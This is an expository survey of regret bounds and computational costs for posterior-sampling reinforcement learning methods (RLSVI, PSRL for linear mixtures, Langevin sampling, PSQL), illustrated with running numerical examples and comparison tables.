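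SH³ log(2HSAk) / (2(n + 1))

in episode k. In the running example (20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 10,000 episodes), the standard deviation is about 407/√(n + 1) by the last episode, although no Q-value can exceed 10. It falls below 10 only after about 1,660 visits.

The proof requires optimism in only a constant share of episodes, because the average sampled value then cannot be far below the true value relative to the spread of the samples. RLSVI therefore needs only one sample per episode. OPSRL, whose proof requires optimism for every row, needed 257 samples per row in the same example.

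Russo's bound is H^(5/2)S^(3/2)√(AT). (The table of results in the PSQL paper by Agrawal and colleagues has H³ instead of H^(5/2), but H³ is the right exponent only with √(AK).) The bound is loose partly because Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the sampled values can be far too high or low early on. *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (Agrawal, Chen and Jiang, 2020) addresses this by clipping, which replaces the sampled Q-value with the highest possible one, H − h + 1, until the learner has visited the state-action pair often enough. This keeps the other sampled values within a range of order H and improves the bound by a factor of √(SH), to H²S√(AT). The new bound also holds with high probability, not only on average.

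With a failure probability of 0.01, the clipping threshold in the running example is about 32 million visits, but a pair can have at most 10,000 visits at each step. All Q-values would stay clipped for the entire run, so all actions would tie and the learner would ignore its data. The bound describes much longer runs, in which the clipped phase adds regret that does not grow with T except through logarithmic factors.

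Agrawal, Chen and Jiang left open whether RLSVI can reach the lower bound. They put the remaining gap at √(SH), but the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H√S. Xiong and colleagues closed the gap in 2022 with a variant, Single Seed Randomization. Lu, Gajane and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private*, note that this variant also clips its values and that its regret is minimax-optimal up to logarithmic factors.

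Single Seed Randomization draws one random number per episode and uses it for every state-action pair, scaled by the uncertainty of that pair. The noise terms then all have the same sign and add up just as the errors do, so they no longer have to be inflated by a factor of √(SH). The method is close to an optimistic algorithm that randomly rescales its bonus in every episode, sometimes to a negative value.

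The table lists the leading terms, without constants and logarithms. The last two columns use the running example.

| Method | Guarantee | Leading term | Size at 10,000 episodes | Episodes until it is below HK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSVI, Osband, Van Roy and Wen | Bayesian, independent Dirichlet priors | H√(HSAT) | 89,000 | 8,000 |
| RLSVI, Russo | worst-case, on average over runs | H^(5/2)S^(3/2)√(AT) | 18 million | 320 million |
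| Clipped RLSVI, Agrawal, Chen and Jiang | worst-case, with high probability | H²S√(AT) | 1.3 million | 1.6 million |
| Single Seed Randomization, Xiong and colleagues | worst-case | H√(SAT) | 28,000 | 800 |

Russo conjectured that a more careful analysis could remove a factor of S from the bound for RLSVI. The 2022 result has the dependence on S that Russo expected, but for a method with a different kind of noise. The next section covers RLSVI's worst-case bound for linear MDPs, which depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

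Lu and colleagues analysed a side effect of the noise, which is that it gives joint differential privacy. This limits how much one user's rewards can affect the actions chosen for others. The limit loosens as K grows, and in the running example it is far too weak to protect anyone.

### Why a value function has no likelihood

RLSVI imitates sampling from a posterior over Q-values, but its samples are not exact. PSRL gets an exact sample of the optimal Q-function by drawing an MDP from the posterior and solving it, but getting such a sample without the MDP is difficult.

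Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. An MDP assigns a probability to every transition, but as Russo notes, a value function does not. Suppose that under one hypothesis, advancing from state 2 at step 2 is worth 0.8, and at step 3 state 3 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 0. Advancing might give no reward and reach state 3 with probability 0.8, or give an average reward of 0.3 and reach state 3 with probability 0.5. Both fit the hypothesis, so it does not determine the probability of reaching state 3.

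RLSVI treats each regression target as the true Q-value plus Gaussian noise. This assumption is only a convenience, because each target includes a sampled value that was never observed. RLSVI also samples the weights for step h + 1 before using the data from step h, so that data cannot change its estimates of later values. In an exact posterior it could, because the Bellman equation links the values at the two steps.

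### Scoring whole Q-functions by their Bellman errors

One can also score each candidate Q-function on all steps at once by its squared Bellman errors, the squared differences between Q_h(s, a) and r + max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s', a') in the records. This score is biased when transitions are random.

Suppose an action gives no reward and leads to one of two states with equal probability. Candidate A assigns these states values of 0 and 10 and the action a value of 5, which satisfies the Bellman equation. Its squared error is 25 in every record, because the next state's value is always 5 above or below the action's value. Candidate B assigns both states a value of 4 and the action a value of 5, which violates the equation, but its squared error is 1. B scores better because the squared error penalizes A for the randomness of the environment.

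Conditional posterior sampling (Dann et al., 2021) corrects this bias by comparing a candidate's error with the errors that other choices of Q_h would produce with the same next-step values. For A, no other value for the action gives an average error below 25, so the excess error is zero. For B, a value of 4 would reduce the error to zero, so the excess error is 1. The method turns the excess errors into a distribution over whole Q-functions, gives extra weight to functions with a high value in the initial state, and follows a function sampled from this distribution for an episode.

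Conditional posterior sampling has a worst-case guarantee and extends well beyond tabular MDPs. According to Agrawal and colleagues, its bound for tabular MDPs is HSA√T, which is a factor of √(SA) above the minimax rate and is about 253,000 in the running example. They also describe the method as computationally intractable. The correction requires averaging over the prior for every candidate's next-step values, and because the steps are linked, the learner can't sample them one at a time as RLSVI does.

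### Using the Bellman equation as the likelihood

In *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, Guo, Ho and Singh (2025) build the likelihood from the Bellman equation. They study undiscounted tasks that end in a terminal state, and their method draws one Q-function from the posterior and acts on it. When rewards and transitions are deterministic, each recorded transition gives an equation that the true Q-values must satisfy, so the likelihood is zero for any Q-function that violates even one of these equations.

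This makes sampling hard. Suppose an action with value q gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with two untried actions, worth x and y. To match the recorded data, the values must satisfy q = 0.5 + max(x, y). The solutions (q, x, y) form a surface with a fold where x = y, and a random step from any point on the surface almost certainly leaves it. Until the learner has explored every state-action pair, infinitely many value functions generally fit the data, and only the prior distinguishes between them.

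Guo and colleagues relax the equations by adding a little artificial noise, which turns the surface into a thin layer. Too much noise makes the samples come from the wrong distribution, but with too little the sampler can hardly move. A random walk with steps of 0.01, for example, needs about a million steps to drift a distance of 10. They therefore keep a population of candidate Q-functions, reduce the noise gradually, and move the candidates with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior density to take long steps that still land in likely places.

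Random transitions cause a different problem, because the Bellman equation then averages over next states and computing the likelihood requires the transition probabilities. Guo and colleagues mostly assume that the learner knows these probabilities or learns them when it tries an action. Otherwise the learner would have to estimate them, which means learning the model that the method was meant to avoid.

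The experiments use Deep Sea, a grid in which the learner reaches the reward only through one long sequence of correct moves, and show that exploring with posterior samples helps there. The method still takes a lot of computation even on small problems, because each step of the sampler checks a candidate against all the data so far, and the total computation grows with the square of the length of the run.

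## Guarantees and costs in linear models

Regret bounds for tabular MDPs grow with the number of states S, because the learner can infer little or nothing about one state from data about the others. With a million states, these bounds are useless in practice. Linear models describe the environment with d features or weights, and their regret bounds depend on d instead of S. Researchers use two such models, which have similar names but differ in what the learner knows at the start.

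### Known models with unknown weights, and the reverse

In a linear-mixture MDP, the next-state probabilities are

P_h(s' | s, a) = ψ(s, a, s') · θ_h,

where ψ(s, a, s') is a known list of d numbers and θ_h is an unknown list of d weights. In the simplest case, the entries of ψ are the next-state probabilities in d known models, and the weights are the proportions in which the environment mixes them.

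In a linear MDP, the probabilities and mean rewards are

P_h(s' | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s') and r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · ρ_h.

Here φ(s, a) is a known list of d features. The learner does not know ρ_h or μ_h(s'), and μ_h(s') is a separate list of d numbers for each next state s'.

Suppose we extend the three-state environment to 1,000 states in a row, and "advance" succeeds with the same unknown probability p everywhere. This is a mixture of two known models, one in which every advance succeeds and one in which every advance fails, with weights p and 1 − p, so d = 2. As a linear MDP, the same environment needs at least 1,000 features if p is below 1. With d features, every row of next-state probabilities is a weighted sum of the same d lists, but none of the 1,000 rows for "advance" is a weighted sum of the others.

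Now suppose each action draws the next state from pool A with known probability x(s, a) and otherwise from pool B, and the learner doesn't know what either pool contains. If the rewards are also linear in x and 1 − x, this is a linear MDP with two features. Written as a linear mixture, it needs about 2,000 weights, because each pool can contain the 1,000 states in any proportions.

So for a given d, neither class contains the other. In the chain, the learner knows the component models but not the weights, while in the example with pools it knows the weights but not the component models.

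### PSRL for linear mixtures

In a linear-mixture MDP, PSRL draws weights for every step from the posterior, builds the model they define, and solves it. Li and Luo (2024), in *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation*, start from the observation that errors in the weights matter only through the average value of the next state. If V(s') is the value of next state s', this average is ψ_V(s, a) · θ_h, where

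ψ_V(s, a) = Σ_{s'} ψ(s, a, s') · V(s').

When the learner advances from state 1 at step 1 in the three-state environment, the next state has value 0.80 after a success and 0.20 after a failure, so ψ_V = (0.80, 0.20). An error of 0.1 in p changes the predicted average by 0.06. In state 3, the learner stays there under both models, so both entries of ψ_V are 2 and an error in p does not change the predicted average.

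Each transition therefore gives a noisy linear measurement of θ_h, and Li and Luo bound how much each one shrinks the posterior covariance on average. They must also account for ψ_V depending on the sampled weights. Let θ_k be the sampled weights, θ* the true weights and Γ their posterior covariance matrix. For a fixed vector x, the average of ((θ_k − θ*) · x)² is 2xᵀΓx. Li and Luo's decoupling lemma shows that if x depends on θ_k or θ*, the square of the average of |(θ_k − θ*) · x| is at most 2d times the average of xᵀΓx, so the dependence adds at most a factor of d.

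The resulting Bayesian regret bound reflects how much the learner knows in advance. If the prior variance of the weights is at most v in every direction, the bound is at most

d√(2H⁴K · log(1 + Kv)).

Over 10,000 episodes, lowering the prior standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the regret bound by a factor of about 21. For any prior with bounded weights, the bound grows as d√(H⁴K), up to logarithmic factors.

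This analysis allows the variance of the next state's value to be of order H² at every step, which makes the rate larger than the minimax rate by a factor of √H. It also assumes that the weights at different steps are independent under the prior, which rules out environments whose unknown dynamics stay the same throughout an episode.

### Controlling the error along the sampled value

In September 2026, Goo and Hong removed both weaknesses for environments with known rewards. They proved that PSRL has Bayesian regret of order d√(H³K), up to logarithmic factors, under any joint prior on bounded weights. This is the minimax rate for linear mixtures.

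In this model the one-step transition error is a single inner product,

(θ_k − θ*) · ψ_V(s, a),

where V is now the value function of the sampled model. The proof needs to control the error in the weights only along the direction ψ_V. It does so with a confidence set that the learner never computes:

1. For every earlier episode, take x = ψ_V(s, a)/H and y = V(s')/H, where V is the value function sampled in that episode and s' is the state that followed. The learner fixed V before the transition, so y equals x · θ* plus noise with mean zero.
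2. Keep every list of weights that predicts the recorded values of y well. This set depends only on the history, so by the posterior sampling lemma the new sample is as likely to belong to it as the true weights are.
3. Measure the width of the set, which is the largest disagreement between two of its members about the current x. If the set contains both θ_k and θ*, the transition error is at most H times the width.

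Goo and Hong show that, at each step h, the total of these errors over K episodes is at most of order d√(total variance), plus a smaller term. The variance is that of the sampled value at the next state. Bounding it by H² at every step would give d√(H²K) per step and d√(H⁴K) over all H steps, which is the older rate. Using the Bellman equation of the sampled model, as in their tabular proof, they show that the variances in a whole episode add up to about 2H² instead of H³, plus a term proportional to the transition errors themselves. The total error over all steps is then of order d√(H · H²K) = d√(H³K). Earlier proofs for optimistic algorithms used optimistic value estimates at this point, which a posterior sample does not provide.

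The theorem multiplies the rate by an unusually large logarithmic term, the fourth power of a logarithmic factor. With d = H = 10 and 10,000 episodes, this term is about 58,000 if we set all unspecified constants to 1. For the same d, H and constants, the bound falls below the trivial limit HK only after about 10¹⁶ episodes, while the rate alone would do so after 1,000.

### Planning over every state

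The bounds for linear mixtures do not grow with S, but the computation does. In the example with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the learner draws only 1,000 weights for a mixture of ten models, whereas tabular PSRL draws a billion Gamma variables. But the learner must then combine the ten models into one, which takes about 10 billion multiplications if every transition is possible, and do another billion for backward induction. Sparse models reduce this work, but the learner still computes a value for every state. For continuous states, Li and Luo assume an integration oracle that computes ψ_V exactly.

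Drawing the weights can be difficult too. With a Dirichlet prior on the weights, the posterior is generally a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, because any of the base models could have produced a given transition. With ten models, the mixture can have more than four trillion components after 100 transitions. Gibbs sampling avoids listing them by alternately assigning each transition to a model and redrawing the weights, but its draws are approximate. Both regret bounds assume exact draws and exact planning.

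### RLSVI in linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the learner can avoid planning over all states. The average value of the next state is φ(s, a) · Σ_{s'} μ_h(s')V(s'), so the Q-values of every policy are linear in the features, with d weights per step. The learner can fit these weights by regression, as RLSVI does, without estimating μ_h.

*Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2019) gives the first worst-case bound for this approach. The bound's leading term, for a variant of RLSVI, is d²H²√T, or d²√(H⁵K).

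The proof requires much more noise than a Bayesian regression would use. Let u(s, a) be the regression's uncertainty about a state-action pair, which is about 1/√n after n visits if no other data are relevant. The error in the estimated Q-value can be of order dH·u. As in Russo's tabular proof, each noise term must be larger than a single error, here by a factor of √H, so its standard deviation is of order dH^(3/2)·u. With d = H = 10, this is about 316/√n, while Q-values are at most 10.

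Such noise can produce absurd sampled values, which then become regression targets for the previous step. Optimistic algorithms usually clip their estimates at the highest possible value, which is harmless because the estimates stay at or above the true values. In RLSVI, clipping lowers high draws but leaves most low ones unchanged. For example, if sampled values have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4, capping them at 10 lowers their mean to about 7.9, so the learner is less likely to be optimistic.

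Zanette and colleagues instead base the decision on the uncertainty u. The learner uses the sample unchanged where u is small and the highest possible value, H − h + 1, where u is large. For intermediate u, it interpolates between the two. Agrawal, Chen and Jiang use a similar rule for tabular RLSVI, with visit counts in place of u.

With d = H = 10, the algorithm starts using the sampled value in a given direction only after roughly a million visits, ignoring logarithms. This phase adds a term of order d⁴H⁵ to the regret bound, which is one billion here. The whole bound falls below HK only after about 140 million episodes.

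The bound also covers environments that are only approximately linear. If the rewards and next-state probabilities deviate from the linear form by at most ε, the regret bound grows by εdH(1 + εdH²)T. With ε = 0.001 in the same example, the increase is 0.2 per step, when the maximum reward is 1. A small modelling error can therefore make the guarantee almost useless, although the actual regret may be much smaller than the bound.

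### The gap to the best optimistic bound

LSVI-UCB, an optimistic algorithm that uses the same kind of regression but adds bonuses instead of noise, has regret of order d^(3/2)√(H⁴K). *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) reports that its successor, LSVI-UCB++, reaches d√(H³K), which is nearly minimax. LSVI-UCB++ gives more weight to observations with lower estimated variance. The bound for RLSVI is larger than the bound for LSVI-UCB++ by a factor of dH, which is 100 in the example.

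Part of this gap already exists in linear bandits, where the general worst-case regret bound for Thompson sampling is d^(3/2)√K, while optimistic algorithms achieve d√K. The difference arises because the learner chooses its arm after drawing the noise. For an arm fixed in advance, only the noise along that arm's direction affects its estimated reward. But the learner tends to choose an arm that points the same way as the noise, so the full length of the noise vector matters. With d independent entries, that length is about √d times the standard deviation of one entry.

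*Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári, 2026) replaces the noise in each arm's estimate with its absolute value. The learner is then at least as optimistic on average as a standard optimistic algorithm, and it needs only one extra maximization per round. The proof is much simpler because it need not treat pessimistic rounds separately, but the bound is still d^(3/2)√K, so occasional pessimism is not the only obstacle to reaching d√K. According to the paper, a sharper analysis from 2025 does reach d√K for Thompson sampling, but only for special sets of arms, such as the unit ball.

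### Replacing the exact draw with noisy gradient steps

RLSVI's Gaussian draw requires a d × d covariance matrix, where d is the number of weights. For a modest neural network with a million weights, this matrix would have a trillion entries. The network's features also change during training, so the learner could not update the matrix one record at a time.

Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, replace the draw with Langevin Monte Carlo, which needs only gradients. If L(w) is the regression loss for weights w, the learner repeats the update

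w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2η/β) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where η is the step size and β controls the spread. Without the noise, this is gradient descent, which ends at the best fit. With the noise, the weights keep moving around the best fit, and for small steps their distribution approaches one proportional to exp(−βL(w)). For a squared loss and a linear model, this is a Gaussian posterior.

For a single weight with loss Λ(w − ŵ)², Ishfaq and colleagues' step size is η = 1/(4Λ), so each update halves the distance to the best fit ŵ and then adds fresh noise. After many updates, the variance settles at 2/(3βΛ), which is a third larger than the exact target's 1/(2βΛ) because the step size is finite.

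When there are several weights, the best-explored direction limits the step size, so they converge slowly in directions with little data. The theorem uses 2κ log(4HKd) updates for each step of the episode, where κ is the ratio of the amount of data in the best-explored direction to that in the least-explored, including the regularization. With d = H = 10 and K = 10,000, this is about 30κ. If the data cover all directions evenly, about 30 updates are enough. If the learner has settled on one good policy, κ can be close to the number of episodes, which would require about 300,000 updates. For so few features, an exact Gaussian draw takes much less computation. The Langevin method is more useful for large networks. Ishfaq and colleagues combined it with deep Q-networks, and the combination matched or beat leading exploration methods on several difficult Atari games.

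In linear MDPs, the regret bound is d^(3/2)H^(3/2)√T, or d^(3/2)√(H⁴K), the same rate as for LSVI-UCB. But the proof shows optimism only with constant probability, so the theorem guarantees the bound with at most about 88% probability. Ishfaq and colleagues show that taking the highest of several sampled Q-values removes this restriction, much as OPSRL does for sampled models.

### Langevin sampling of whole models

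The same idea can produce approximate posterior samples for PSRL. In *Isoperimetry is All We Need*, Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu (2024) study when this works for models that need not be linear. They assume the log-Sobolev inequality, which limits how much of a distribution's probability can lie in separate regions that a random walk rarely moves between. A constant α measures the strength of this limit, and equals 1/σ² for a Gaussian with variance σ². Unlike log-concavity, a common assumption, the inequality allows distributions with several peaks.

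The condition is broad partly because it allows α to be tiny. If you add a bounded function to the logarithm of a density, the inequality still holds, but the guaranteed α falls by a factor of e² for every unit of that function's range. A range of 10 reduces it by a factor of almost 500 million. The bound on computation grows like 1/α².

Jorge and colleagues prove Bayesian regret of order √(dHT), or H√(dK), for exact samples and for sufficiently accurate Langevin samples, where d is the dimension of the model. This rate requires α to grow in proportion to the amount of data, so the posterior must narrow in every direction. The three-state environment can violate this assumption, because a learner that stays in state 1 learns nothing about p. The assumption therefore removes some of the difficulty of exploration. Under a weaker condition on the data distribution, their bound for exact PSRL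 is H·T^(3/4).

With d = H = 10 and 10,000 episodes, the Langevin sampler needs about 3.3 million gradient evaluations per episode on average, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The learner must then solve the sampled model.

### An actor-critic with a Langevin critic

Actor-critic methods store a policy, the actor, separately from the estimated Q-values, the critic. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Asad and colleagues, 2026) uses Langevin updates for the critic. After each episode, the algorithm multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × its estimated Q-value) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, so the policy changes gradually. PSRL and RLSVI instead switch to a newly sampled policy in every episode.

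Earlier methods of this kind had no explicit formula for the policy and recomputed it from past Q-functions. When these functions are clipped, they don't add up to a single linear function, so the learner has to store and evaluate all of them. Lin and colleagues instead fit a small set of policy weights by regression after every update. With 10 features each for the critic and the policy, 4 actions, 10 steps and a target accuracy of 0.1, this reduces the computation for acting from about 400,000 operations per episode to 400.

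If the policy features can represent the estimated Q-values well enough, the method finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε² when it reuses all past data. This corresponds to regret that grows like √K over K episodes. If it uses only data from the current policy, the number of episodes grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving ε requires 16 times as many episodes instead of 4 times as many.

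### Gaussian processes and unbounded states

A robot's position and velocity are continuous, and their dynamics may not be linear in any known features. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* studies environments where the next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise, with f drawn from a Gaussian process. If the rewards are known and bounded, the Bayesian regret is at most of order H√(γ_T T), ignoring factors that do not depend on H or T. The expected information gain γ_T measures how much the T observations reveal about f. If f is a weighted sum of d known bounded functions, γ_T grows like d log T.

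Gaussian noise can in principle move the state anywhere, which undermines the usual proofs. Many of them use the largest information gain that any sequence of states could provide. If each state can lie far from all the earlier ones, every observation can provide almost entirely new information, and for common kernels the largest gain is (T/2) log(1 + 1/σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. With σ = 1 this is about 0.35T, so the regret bound is worse than the trivial one.

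The proof avoids this by showing that the learner almost certainly stays in a small region:

1. The first state is Gaussian, so it lies within a ball of moderate radius with high probability.
2. If the state at one step lies within a ball, the next state is at most the largest value of f over that ball and the bounded set of actions, plus noise.
3. The Borell–TIS inequality shows that the largest value of a Gaussian process rarely exceeds its average by much. This average grows very slowly with the size of the ball.
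4. Repeating the argument for all H steps gives a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with T.

The slow growth in item 3 resembles that of the maximum of independent Gaussian draws, which averages about 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 draws and 4.9 for a million. The argument holds for any algorithm because it covers every action the learner could take. But it requires a single upper limit on the prior variance of f everywhere. This excludes linear dynamics with Gaussian coefficients, where the variance of f grows with distance from the origin.

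The proof bounds the model error within the ball by chaining, which compares f on increasingly fine grids and adds up the small differences. Earlier bounds based on confidence sets grew linearly with the information gain rather than with its square root. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound for Gaussian process priors had the square root, but it included a factor exponential in the information gained during one episode and required a four-times differentiable kernel. The new proof needs only a bounded, Hölder-continuous kernel, which allows much rougher functions.

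The theorem still assumes a planning oracle for each sampled f.

### Bounds and computation compared

The table omits constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. In it, k is the current episode number and d_x is the number of policy features. Of the sampling methods listed, only PSRL for linear mixtures provably reaches the minimax rate, and its computation grows with the number of states.

| Model | Method | Kind of regret | Bound | Computation in episode k |
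|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture | PSRL, Li and Luo | Bayesian, independent steps | d√(H⁴K) | posterior draw, then dS²AH to build and solve the model |
| Linear mixture | PSRL, Goo and Hong | Bayesian, any prior, known rewards | d√(H³K) | the same |
| Linear MDP | RLSVI with default values, Zanette and colleagues | worst-case | d²√(H⁵K) | d²AHk |
| Linear MDP | Langevin value iteration, Ishfaq and colleagues | worst-case, with at most 88% probability | d^(3/2)√(H⁴K) | new regression targets and 2κ log(4HKd) gradient steps for each of the H steps |
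| Linear MDP | actor-critic, Lin and colleagues | worst-case, with expressive policy features | grows like √K if it reuses data | d_x·HA to act, plus updates of actor and critic |
| Linear MDP | LSVI-UCB++, optimistic | worst-case | d√(H³K) | three regressions for each of the H steps |
| Log-Sobolev posterior | Langevin PSRL, Jorge and colleagues | Bayesian, posterior narrows in every direction | H√(dK) | on average T + T^(3/2)/d gradient evaluations, plus one plan |
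| Gaussian process | PSRL | Bayesian | H√(γ_T T) | posterior from about kH records, plus optimal control of the sampled system |

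## Sampling action values at every step

RLSVI and similar algorithms avoid sweeping over every state, but before each episode they still run one regression for each of the H steps. Agrawal and colleagues' Q-learning with posterior sampling (PSQL) avoids these regressions too. It stores a mean and a visit count for every combination of step, state and action. At each step it samples Q-values only for the actions in the current state, plays the action with the largest sample, and updates one mean and one count.

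### Q-learning without a model

Q-learning dates from 1989. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s at step h, receives reward r and reaches state s'. It forms a bootstrapped target z, which is r plus its current estimate of the value of s' at the next step. It then moves its stored Q-value towards the target:

Q̂_h(s, a) ← (1 − α_n) · Q̂_h(s, a) + α_n · z.

Here n is the number of visits to this state-action pair at this step, including the current one, and α_n is the learning rate.

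Backward induction would average over all S possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Q-learning uses only the next state that occurred and averages over repeated visits, so it needs no probabilities and has no model to solve. But information spreads more slowly. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-free Posterior Sampling via Learning Rate Randomization* that planning once can carry information from the last step to the first, while Q-learning needs at least H episodes because each update carries it back only one step.

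With a learning rate of α_n = 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of all targets so far. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) argues that the rate must instead be of order H/n, which gives recent targets more weight. PSQL uses (H + 1)/(H + n).

Early targets are poor because the learner computes them when it knows little about the next step. Suppose H = 3 and the first 10 of 100 targets are each too high by 3. With a learning rate of 1/n, the final estimate is 0.30 too high. With 4/(3 + n), those ten targets have a total weight of only 0.00016, so the error is about 0.0005.

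The faster rate also limits how much errors grow as they pass back through the episode. Each target affects many later estimates of the same Q-value. Under (H + 1)/(H + n), its weights in all these estimates add up to at most 1 + 1/H, so passing an error back through H steps multiplies it by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is below 2.72. Under 1/n, the weights of the first target add up to about 9.8 over 10,000 visits, and the same bound over ten steps is about eight billion.

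### The update as Bayesian inference

Agrawal and colleagues derive this update from Bayes' rule. They assume that before visit n, the belief about a Q-value is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²/(n − 1), and that the target z is the Q-value plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Bayes' rule adds the precisions (inverse variances) of the belief and the target. The new belief has mean ((n − 1)μ + z)/n and variance σ²/n. This mean update is Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n.

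To get the faster rate, Agrawal and colleagues set the variance of the noise to σ²/(H + 1), so that each target counts as H + 1 observations. The precisions now add up to (n + H)/σ², and the new mean is

((n − 1)μ + (H + 1)z)/(n + H) = (1 − α_n)μ + α_n·z, with α_n = (H + 1)/(H + n).

This is the desired mean, but the variance, σ²/(n + H), is too small for targets that may be biased. Agrawal and colleagues correct it by changing the optimization problem that Bayes' rule solves. The ordinary posterior maximizes the expected log-likelihood of the target minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a measure of how far the distribution has moved. They add the distribution's entropy, multiplied by H/n, to this objective, which favours wider distributions. The solution is the ordinary posterior raised to the power n/(n + H) and rescaled, which has the same mean but a variance of σ²/n.

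The derivation is more an interpretation of the learning rate than a prediction of it, since the noise variance and the entropy weight were free choices that reproduce the rate from 2018. The result is also not an exact posterior over Q-values, because the Gaussian likelihood is used only for convenience, as in RLSVI.

### One step by hand

Take the three-state environment, where H = 3, and let σ² = 1. When it samples, PSQL uses the variance σ²/(n + 1), which is finite even for an untried action. Suppose the learner has stored these values after some episodes:

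| Step | State | Action | Mean | Visits | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | stay | 0.30 | 63 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | advance | 0.50 | 36 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 2 | stay | 0.20 | 4 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 2 | advance | 0.75 | 24 | 0.200 |

The learner starts in state 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. It draws one value for each action in state 1, say 0.37 for staying and 0.55 for advancing, so it advances. It receives no reward and reaches state 2.
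2. For each action in state 2, it adds the standard deviation to the mean, which gives 0.65 for staying and 0.95 for advancing. It selects advancing, the action with the higher total.
3. It draws J values from the Gaussian for that action. With J = 5, they might be 0.64, 0.91, 0.78, 1.05 and 0.70. The target is the reward plus the largest draw, 0 + 1.05.
4. This is visit 37, so the learning rate is 4/40 = 0.1. The new mean for advancing from state 1 is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.555, and the count rises to 37.

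In Bayesian terms, the learner combines 36 earlier observations with mean 0.50 and a target that counts as four observations of 1.05, so the updated mean is (18 + 4.2)/40 = 0.555. The other 17 entries in the learner's table don't change. The learner then draws new values for the two actions in state 2 and plays the one with the larger draw.

A simpler version, PSQL*, draws one value for each action in the next state and builds its target from the largest. If the draws were 0.12 for staying and 0.64 for advancing, the new mean would be 0.514.

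### Why one sample defeats the proof

PSQL* is the more natural algorithm, but nobody has proved a regret bound for it. The usual proofs for sampling methods first show that a sample is optimistic with some constant probability p. Q-learning uses the estimates for one step to build the targets for the step before, so the proof requires optimism at both steps. If the estimates at step H are optimistic with probability p, the argument guarantees optimism with probability only p² at step H − 1, and p^H at step 1. With p = 0.16, the guaranteed probability at step 1 is 0.4% for three steps and about 10⁻⁸⁰ for a hundred.

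Russo's one-sample proof for RLSVI does not carry over to Q-learning, because RLSVI recomputes all its values before each episode, while the stored values in Q-learning mix targets from many earlier episodes, each with its own random draws.

The shrinking probability is a weakness of the proof, and the algorithm itself may be fine. In the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, PSQL* had lower regret than PSQL.

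### Why many samples everywhere also cause trouble

The usual remedy, as in OPSRL, is to draw J samples and take the largest. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this also fails in Q-learning if the learner does it at every step. If a single sample has an error of about ε, their bound on the error of the largest of J samples is roughly ε√J at the last step. The update one step earlier uses this inflated value and takes a maximum again, which raises the bound to ε√(J²), and after H steps it is ε√(J^H). Even with J = 2, the factor √(J^H) is 32 for ten steps and about 10¹⁵ for a hundred.

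They present this as a rough argument, and it is probably too pessimistic. Elsewhere, their proof bounds the largest of J Gaussian draws to at most about √(2 log(J/δ)) standard deviations above the mean, where δ is the permitted failure probability. This bound grows much more slowly than √J.

### One sample to act, many for the target

PSQL draws one sample per action to choose what to play. It draws J samples only when computing the target, all from the action with the highest mean plus standard deviation, which the paper calls â. In the example, â was "advance".

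The first part of the proof shows that the targets are optimistic. If the targets for the next step are optimistic, with high probability no stored mean is more than one standard deviation below the true Q-value. The mean plus standard deviation of the optimal action is then at least the true value of the state, and the same sum for â is at least as high. A draw for â exceeds its sum with probability 16%, so the largest of J draws almost certainly does. The target for the previous step is therefore optimistic too. Because this holds with high probability at every step, the probability of optimism no longer shrinks geometrically.

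The second part shows that the target is not too far above the value the learner acts on. This is difficult because the learner may play a well-tried action while â remains uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.023 − Aδ, the learner plays an action whose variance is at least 1/(2 log(1/δ)) times that of â. With δ = 0.001, this ratio is about a fourteenth. The uncertainty of the actions the learner plays therefore limits the gap on average, and every visit reduces that uncertainty.

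This argument works only if δ is small. With ten actions, 0.023 − Aδ is positive only if δ is below about 0.0023. At δ = 0.001 the probability is about 0.013, and part of the regret bound contains its reciprocal, 78.

### The bound and the remaining factor H

In any tabular MDP, even one whose dynamics change from step to step, PSQL's regret is at most of order H²√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound exceeds the minimax rate of H√(SAT) by a factor of H.

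Most of this excess comes from the learning rate. It gives recent targets most of the weight, so after n visits the mean is about as accurate as an average of only n/H targets. Next-state values are at most H, so the error is about √(H² × H/n) = √(H³/n). These errors sum to √(H³SAK) = H√(SAT) over all visits at one step of the episode, and to H²√(SAT) over all H steps.

To cover such errors, the theorem uses samples with variance 64H³ log(KH/δ)/(n + 1). In the running example (20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 10,000 episodes) with δ = 0.001, the standard deviation is about 1,086/√(n + 1), while no Q-value exceeds 10. The standard deviation falls below 10 only after about 11,800 visits, more than are possible in the run. Agrawal and colleagues used a far smaller variance in their tests.

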